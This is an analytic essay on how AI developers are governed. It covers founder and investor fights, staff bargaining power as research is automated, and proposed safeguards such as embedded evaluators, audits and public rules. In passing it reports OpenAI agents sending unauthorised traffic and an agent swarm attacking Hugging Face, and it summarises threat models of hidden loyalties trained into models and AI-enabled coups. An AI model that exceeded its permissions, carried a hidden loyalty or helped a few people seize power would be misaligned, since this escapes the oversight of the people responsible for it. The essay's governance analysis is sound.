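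*Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) traces the quarrel between Stability AI's investors and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, through interviews with 20 people and hundreds of pages of documents. The investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million investment in September 2022 at a $1 billion valuation. By the end of January 2023, the Coatue partner on Stability's board thought the company needed a new chief executive. Coatue gave up its board seat in October 2023, and 19 days later it sent a letter demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company negotiate a sale. Mostaque stayed, saying that he had a majority of the votes and that no mechanism existed for removing him.

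He resigned five months later anyway. Stability's computing bills had been rising while its cash ran down, and unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had no large cloud company backing it. It had failed to raise money at a reported valuation of about $4 billion, although Intel and the server maker Supermicro later invested. Mostaque attributed his resignation to the personal strain of the job and said other people would be better at expanding the business. Lack of money may not be the whole reason he left, but his voting control did not give Stability the money it needed for computing.

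Legal control was also less valuable at Stability than at most developers. The company published the weights of its main models, so researchers who left could keep using them. Several of the people behind Stable Diffusion left in March 2024, and in August they launched a competitor, Black Forest Labs.

In June 2024 a group of investors that included Coatue and Lightspeed put new money into Stability, and the company got a new chief executive. They had lost a contest over votes but later got much of what they wanted because the company needed their cash. By then they had less to gain, and one investor had told Mathews and Garfinkle that the stake was "definitely not gonna make me rich".

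### Musk keeps xAI and loses its co-founders

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. All eleven had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Six had left by 11 February, and the other five left over the next seven weeks. They included Jimmy Ba, who co-wrote the paper on Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks.

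They left one or two at a time and made no joint public demand. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models, though he praised the company's prospects in his farewell post. Musk told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. He could treat the departures as a reorganisation because his votes elect the whole board, as SpaceX told investors.

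xAI's research suffered. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that xAI had paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. The project's leader had left within weeks of taking over. Musk began rereading the applications of people xAI had rejected and publicly apologised to them.

In August 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion nine months earlier. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relays a report in The Information that Musk told Cursor's staff their job was to help xAI catch up. The price indicates how much an owner may have to spend on people and products after keeping control of a laboratory that has lost its leading researchers. It doesn't measure what xAI's co-founders were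 worth, since Cursor also had a popular product and SpaceX might have bought it anyway.

Musk had other assets to fall back on. xAI's Colossus data centre had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips, and computing power earns money even when the company's own research is in trouble. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) lists a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. At that rate, the contract would bring in $15 billion a year, about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

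The departures didn't stop the stock market listing either, which raised $75 billion in June. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union pension funds, complained that the prospectus hadn't mentioned them. SOC thought SpaceX should have considered whether xAI was still worth the $250 billion it had paid after losing so many staff. SOC owns no SpaceX shares, though, and buyers, who could have read about the departures in the newspapers, seem to have been betting more on Musk, or on the rockets and satellites, than on xAI's researchers.

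### Departures from Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati was OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in 2023 and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Keegan notes in *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI* that co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz. In July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave.

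OpenAI and Murati both announced the January moves but differ about why they happened. WIRED's *Two Thinking Machines Lab Cofounders Are Leaving to Rejoin OpenAI* cites a memo in which Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving and that she dismissed him that Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that Simo had also written publicly that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks". Murati said only that the company had parted ways with Zoph, and named Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer.

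Murati replaced a senior colleague within a day, whereas OpenAI's board had failed to replace Altman. According to press reports in 2025, her board vote outweighed those of all the other directors combined, so no one could overrule her. Rival companies wanted only a few of her employees, so the remaining staff had no reason to fear that most of their colleagues would suddenly leave.

Keeping control protected her job better than it protected the company's prospects. Fortune (2026) put the company's valuation at $12 billion that week, when the company was reportedly raising money at $50 billion. An investor considering the higher valuation would have had good reason to ask who still worked there.

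### What lets an owner hold out

| Case | Who controlled the computing power, models and cash | Could staff leave together? | Was the person in control also chief executive? | Could the owner wait? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The nonprofit controlled the models; Microsoft supplied computing power and money | Yes, to Microsoft | No | No | The chief executive returned |
| DeepMind, 2021 | Google | Only with a very rich backer | No | Yes | Google refused |
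| Stability AI, 2023–24 | The founder, but with rented computers, published models and little cash | Some did, to start a rival | Yes | No | The founder resigned |
| xAI, 2024–26 | Musk's companies | No offer for the whole group | Yes | Yes | Musk kept control |
| Thinking Machines, 2025–26 | Murati's company, with rented computers | A few at a time | Yes | For a while | Murati kept control |

Stability and xAI are the most useful pair to compare. At both, the founder held the votes and many of the leading researchers left. Musk could afford to replace them and Mostaque couldn't, which suggests that cash and computing power determined whether a founder could withstand the departures. But the companies differed in other ways, including how much investors trusted the founder.

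An owner can refuse the staff's demands if the company's money will last until it can replace the people who leave. Suppose replacing them takes 18 months and the company spends $200 million a month in the meantime. It needs $3.6 billion, so it can let them leave if it has $5 billion in the bank. If it has only $1 billion, it will run out of money after five months and have to explain to new investors why its researchers left.

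An employee petition is weaker when no other employer is offering to hire all the signatories. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a research paper. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter of protest, over three times as many as signed at OpenAI in 2023. They had not threatened to resign, no rival was offering to hire them all, and Google did not bring her back.

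A chief executive who also owns the company is secure in the job because nobody can dismiss them, but this does little to stop staff from leaving, as they did at xAI. By contrast, a guardian body neither runs the company nor supplies its computing power. But the directors it appoints might be able to hold out longer now than in 2023. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before Anthropic's listing, its directors could probably dismiss the chief executive and pay the bills for a year or more without asking investors for money.

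Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since rich owners tend to have both computing power and patience. The DeepMind talks also ended before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer companies were bidding for researchers. Google might have found it harder to refuse DeepMind in 2023.

### Skill that the company can own

Researchers take their skill with them when they leave, but a company can copy a model's weights, restrict who uses them and keep them after everyone who built the model has resigned. When a model takes over a research task from people, the company therefore owns the means of doing that task. Researchers contribute to this shift, because the code they write and the corrections they give to AI systems can serve as training data for the next model.

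The effect on bargaining power isn't steady, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. It has 100 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Each experiment takes 100 hours of their time, with 80 spent writing and running the code and 20 spent choosing the question and interpreting the answer.

| | Experiments a year | Lost if one researcher leaves | Researchers who can leave before output falls |
|---|---|---|---|
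| People do everything | 2,000 | 20 | 0 |
| AI does the 80 hours, with plenty of chips | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| AI does the 80 hours, with chips for 4,000 experiments | 4,000 | 0 | 60 |
| AI does everything, with chips for 4,000 experiments | 4,000 | 0 | 100 |

Under partial automation, losing one researcher does five times as much damage, provided the laboratory has enough chips to keep all its researchers busy. If chips are scarce, 40 people can supply all the judgement the laboratory needs. The staff could still threaten to leave together, but this would harm the company only if more than 60 left. Once AI does all the work, departures no longer harm the company.

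Executives could lose bargaining power in the same way. By threatening to quit, Hart and Moore's entrepreneur could keep 5 of the second year's 10, instead of the 2 he had agreed to, because the assets were worthless without him. If the assets could earn 7 without him, he and the lender would have only 3 to bargain over. An equal split would give him 1.5, which is less than the agreed 2, so he would do better to keep his promise.

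Automated research should therefore help investors and guardian bodies replace an executive, provided that they can take over the systems as well as the legal title, which is not certain. If the chief executive decides who may use the most capable models and what instructions those models follow, he has real authority over the systems that do the company's most valuable work. The directors may not know how to access those systems without him.

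A company may not control the AI its researchers use. According to Pearl, Bloomberg found that xAI's own staff often wrote code with Claude, Anthropic's model. A laboratory in that position depends less on its engineers but more on a competitor, which could raise prices or cut off access.

### Code, hiring and pay in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony that AI writes almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that most of the 80 hours have already been automated. The remaining 20 are harder to measure, because good questions are harder to count than lines of code. Developers intend to automate those hours too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. When Ba left xAI in February, he predicted that such loops would probably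 be running within twelve months, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026).

Meta's reported offers and Nvidia's August deal with Poolside suggest that top researchers have not become cheaper. Companies that sell automated programming also continued to hire. Cursor lost 45 people between April and August 2026, but Pearl reports that Cursor's total headcount had recently grown. This is consistent with the example of the laboratory where AI does the 80 hours, chips are plentiful, and each person has become more valuable.

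In November, SpaceX's AI group laid off about 60 people, most of the team that worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Layoffs from one product at one company are poor evidence of automation, since a company that had changed its priorities would make the same cuts.

High pay is also consistent with staff soon losing their power. A company that expects AI to take over research within two years has good reason to pay heavily for the people who can get it there first. Researchers who expect the same have reason to ask for cash now instead of shares that vest over four years. A shift towards shorter vesting periods or larger signing bonuses might therefore be an earlier warning that staff are losing power than a fall in total pay.

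### Whether a few insiders could manage alone

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Their starting point is that anyone who wanted to do this has always needed many other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, that protection disappears. They describe three ways it could happen:

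- Leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people go on to use and trust.
- A few people get sole access to much more capable AI than anyone else has, for instance for planning or for cyberattacks.

Staff at an AI developer are among the people who could now prevent this, because someone has to train the hidden loyalty into the model, and that person could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. The fewer people a project needs, the easier it is to pick only those who won't object. That would leave the formal checks, which are weakest where the owner and the chief executive are the same person. According to Pearl, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that AI would become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Nobody else at SpaceX has the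 votes to overrule him on that.

Economists have a good reason to doubt that staff will lose their power so quickly. *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) argues that when AI makes prediction cheaper, the things people use alongside it, including human judgement, become more valuable. In a laboratory, that judgement would mean knowing which of 10,000 possible experiments should get the chips. xAI gives the argument some support, because it fell behind despite having plenty of money and one of the largest collections of chips in the world. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because Musk blamed the way xAI was originally built, and the people who left had built it.

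The two sides disagree mostly about how long judgement will stay scarce. If AI systems learn to choose good experiments about as quickly as they learnt to write code, judgement will stay highly paid for only a few years. High pay for judgement may also be a poor measure of the bargaining power of staff as a whole. Suppose ten people in the invented laboratory supply all the judgement that AI lacks. They could ask for enormous pay, but the other 90 could no longer stop anything by leaving. An executive would need only those ten people to agree before proceeding with something that the rest of the company thought reckless.

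A guardian body would gain from automation only if the systems kept working for whoever it appointed. In 2023 OpenAI's interim chief executives had the title but could not get the staff to follow them. At an automated developer, a successor would need the access credentials, and systems designed to obey the current officeholder instead of the previous one. Altman's supporters only threatened to leave and join him, but a dismissed executive who still had the credentials could take the automated workforce with him.

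## Safeguards and the weakness each one addresses

Most proposed safeguards fix one weakness before any dispute starts. For example, a board can make sure that the chief executive is not the only person with access to the company's most capable AI systems. A safeguard might give guardians better information, make an executive easier to replace, reduce the staff's power to leave together, or restrain people whom nobody can dismiss. A company usually needs several, because fixing one weakness often leaves the others in place.

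### Information and staff for the guardians

A guardian body can have the right to see everything and still learn little if it has no staff, as may be the case at the OpenAI Foundation. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2 per cent of what the Foundation said it would spend over the next year. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, they would make it easier for the overseer to learn the truth, so it would make more decisions itself. Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits, so the company would have to pay for the trustees' staff, ideally under a contract that stopped executives from cutting the funding after an unwelcome report.

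Denmark has long had industrial foundations, which control businesses such as the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies under Danish foundations borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. They also replaced their managers less often, which could reflect patience or entrenchment.

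Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied more than a hundred companies controlled by foundations and found that the companies performed better when there was more distance between the foundation's managers and the company's, for instance when fewer people sat on both boards. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both. The comparison is imperfect because Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, which a foundation can read in the accounts. Their result may also arise because well-run foundations are more likely to choose separate boards.

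Novo Nordisk's foundation has about 28 per cent of the shares and 77 per cent of the votes, and it used that control in 2025 after the share price had fallen by more than half. The chief executive left, and later the chairman and six other independent directors stood down after disagreeing with the foundation about who should be on the board. The foundation's chair replaced the chairman. The new chairman had run the company for sixteen years and knew the business as well as the people he was overruling. Novo's patents and factories would also have stayed with the company if staff had left in protest.

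People who know enough to oversee an AI developer have often worked for one, or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before anyone moves between an oversight team and a job at the company. This would protect the team's independence but make good people harder to hire.

### Deputies, contracts and credentials

Succession planning makes losing an executive less disruptive. Steve Jobs took three medical leaves from Apple between 2004 and 2011, and Tim Cook ran the company each time. When Jobs resigned in August 2011, suppliers and investors had already seen Cook do the job. Apple is a single, unusually successful example, but a board could copy the method cheaply by having a deputy act as chief executive for a month each year.

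A board could also require two officers to negotiate every large computing contract, one of whom the chief executive could dismiss only with the board's consent. Access to the most capable models could require two people in the same way.

These rules depend on the deputies' cooperation. Mira Murati looked like a prepared successor at OpenAI in 2023, but within two days of Altman's removal she was helping him return. A board therefore needs to know whether a deputy would accept the job against the chief executive's wishes, though that is awkward to ask someone who works for him.

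A good successor also doesn't stop the staff from leaving together. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made that threat believable, so a guardian body might try to rule out such offers beforehand. Competitors can't simply agree not to hire from one another. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees over such agreements. It is more defensible for one investor to promise, in a financing contract, not to recruit the company's workforce for a year, and courts tend to judge such promises case by case. This would bind the cloud companies best able to hire a whole laboratory's staff, but they would want better terms in return, and other employers could still make offers.

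### A named person and a tested stop

In a large company, it may be impossible to tell afterwards who made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision have a named owner and a written record, completed before anyone acts on the decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

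The record would have to cover more than releases. Under this scheme, one person would have been responsible for the June 2026 advice that OpenAI didn't need to stop a suspicious test, and anyone who disagreed would have been entitled to a written answer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to say publicly who can stop a training run or a release. The answer would have to include a name, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested in front of an independent observer. A company that has never stopped anything could say so, which they consider more useful than describing a process.

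Another proposed safeguard is to publish two measurements for each new generation of models: how long the company took to build it, and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. Neither measurement shows that a model is safe. If review time keeps growing relative to build time, the company may be starting new models before it has understood the problems of the last one. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

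Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has similarly required British banks to name the person responsible for each of their main functions. In 2018, regulators imposed the first penalty under the regime, fining Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He stayed in the job for three more years, so the penalty did not make him easier to replace.

Personal blame can also encourage the wrong kind of caution, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge people on how they made a decision, not on how it turned out. They admit that a company could log objections after the event and that governance theory doesn't prove their measures would work. Three of them develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The scheme would help least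 at SpaceX, where Elon Musk could put his name to every decision and nobody else would have enough votes to act on the record.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this access matters because the Hugging Face attack arose long before release, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it.

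Anthropic admitted a team from METR the next month, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, offices and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to cut narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

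OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

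| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | An American bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk team | Limited by agreed rules | Whatever it asks for, by law |
| Publication | Its own reports, with narrow cuts | Public reports, including the limits on its work | Most findings stay confidential, but formal orders are public |
| Power to stop anything | None | None | Yes |
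| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic | It ends after four months unless renewed | Only lawmakers |

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor has funding the bank doesn't control, escalating sanctions known in advance, and the power to impose the most severe ones. METR has independent funding but lacks the other two.

Gyges (2026) is harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calling METR too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges's criticism is fair if METR is judged as a regulator, but it matters less if METR's main job is to produce evidence for people who do have power, such as Anthropic's trustees. The trustees have lacked what Aghion and Tirole call hard information,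 and METR's findings could supply some of it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on decisions.

Research on banks suggests that close supervision can reduce risk. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive extra attention from supervisors. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared these banks with similar banks in other districts that received less. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and didn't grow more slowly or earn less. But supervisors who see a problem don't always act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as comparable banks. Credit Suisse collapsed the same month, after Switzerland's regulator had worried about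 it for years.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
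- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer could matter most, since it gives directors information that hasn't passed through the chief executive. Google and Meta have no guardian body, so the layer would be new for them. Its value depends on who appoints the committee. Zuckerberg and Musk can replace every director of their companies, so a committee that resisted either of them could be removed by the next shareholders' meeting. Anthropic's trustees could fill the committee through the directors they elect.

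The accord creates no legal duty. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and set up internal teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the board committee's first compliance meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

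Each company will hire its own auditor, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests why that is risky. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar pooled fund for AI evaluators, which the accord could adopt without giving auditors any new powers.

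### Expiry dates and attorneys general

An expiry date on founders' extra votes addresses the problem of a controller whom nobody can dismiss. The discount website Groupon gave up its special voting shares in 2016, five years after listing. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies whose founders had permanent extra votes with those whose founders' extra votes expired. Seven or more years after listing, the first group traded at a significant discount to the second.

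At a mission-driven developer, an expiry date on the founders' voting rights could give investors power over the mission. Anthropic could avoid this by passing the founders' votes to its trust, which would then elect all seven directors. That would prevent a stalemate between founders and trustees, but it would give complete control to trustees who choose their own successors and lose nothing if they are wrong.

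Attorneys general are a check on the guardians. The strongest precedent is Hershey, whose controlling trust decided in 2002 to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trustees abandoned it. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. The attorney general was running for governor at the time and said the sale would hurt the local community. He could restrain the trustees, but it is much less clear that he was serving the school the trust supports.

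The same power let California and Delaware extract terms from OpenAI, but it probably doesn't reach Anthropic in the same way because the Long-Term Benefit Trust isn't a charity. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company, and groups of shareholders with large enough long-term holdings, could enforce the trust agreement, but these are the parties the trustees are supposed to restrain. Letting a public official sue as well would be a simple improvement, though its effect would depend on that official's interest in AI.

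### When rivals would gain from one company's caution

These measures make it easier for someone inside or near a company to say no, but that may achieve little if a competitor carries on. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Hassabis and Musk broadly agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the leaders as saying that the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone.

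Each of the essay's three steps needs wider cooperation than the last. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own. Common limits on the rate of progress would need cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The last step would need agreements with authoritarian governments, which Amodei thought unlikely to go very far.

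Suppose a company's trustees can delay a model by three months, which would reduce the chance that it causes a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. With probability q, a less careful rival takes the lead during the delay, and the chance of a disaster becomes 4 per cent. Delay lowers the overall risk only if

4q + (1 − q) < 2

which means if q is less than one third. Better information would help the trustees to estimate these figures, and secure seats would let them act on the answer, but neither would change what the rival does. A rule that also made the rival wait would bring q close to zero, and the trustees should then always delay. Anthropic's reported decision not to hold back a dangerous model once a competitor has released a comparable one follows the same logic.

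Internal governance can still help, because many precautions take almost no time. For example, OpenAI could have switched on its monitors during its cyber tests with hardly any risk to its lead. Companies also give up some things voluntarily. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

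Agreements between companies would depend on governance inside each one, because competitors have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if one executive can secretly break it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying such promises. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once a set number of developers have signed it, so that no developer has to stop first. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 treaty.

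Amodei (2026) argues more optimistically in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition for staff spreads good practice. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His only evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

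### Markets or public rules instead of guardians

Some people think guardian bodies are the wrong tool, and one alternative is to rely on customers, insurers and courts. A hospital can use an AI system only as far as it can defend the resulting decisions, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a developer could sell more if it can show who checked its system. They accept that this works only if buyers ask for that information.

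Markets handle the largest risks badly, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. They would refuse to spend $5 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent four times that much expected harm.

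Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers, who could choose whether to join. Those who did would gain protection from certain lawsuits when customers misused their models. Ball thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try out different methods. The danger is that developers would pick the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the record of American banking gives reason for concern. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that when state and federal supervisors took turns examining the same banks, the federal supervisors downgraded them nearly twice as often.

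Unlike internal safeguards, public rules still apply when the people change. They bind a new chief executive, as well as a researcher who resigns in protest and joins a competitor in the same country. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei compared this to aviation regulators' inspections of aircraft, The Decoder reports. By November he was proposing legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement.

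A public regulator would face the same information problem as the guardians. Apollo Research (2026) warns that existing rules, such as the European Union's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York, could fail to achieve their aims unless governments and evaluators get deeper access to models. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company could move its work beyond a regulator's borders.

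Governments can also press developers to be less cautious, as in the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use. An official with the power to block a release could use it to punish a developer for being cautious, and a company with no one inside to defend its mission would probably give in sooner. A law that set minimum duties, left companies free to be stricter and let courts review the regulator's decisions would reduce that danger, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.
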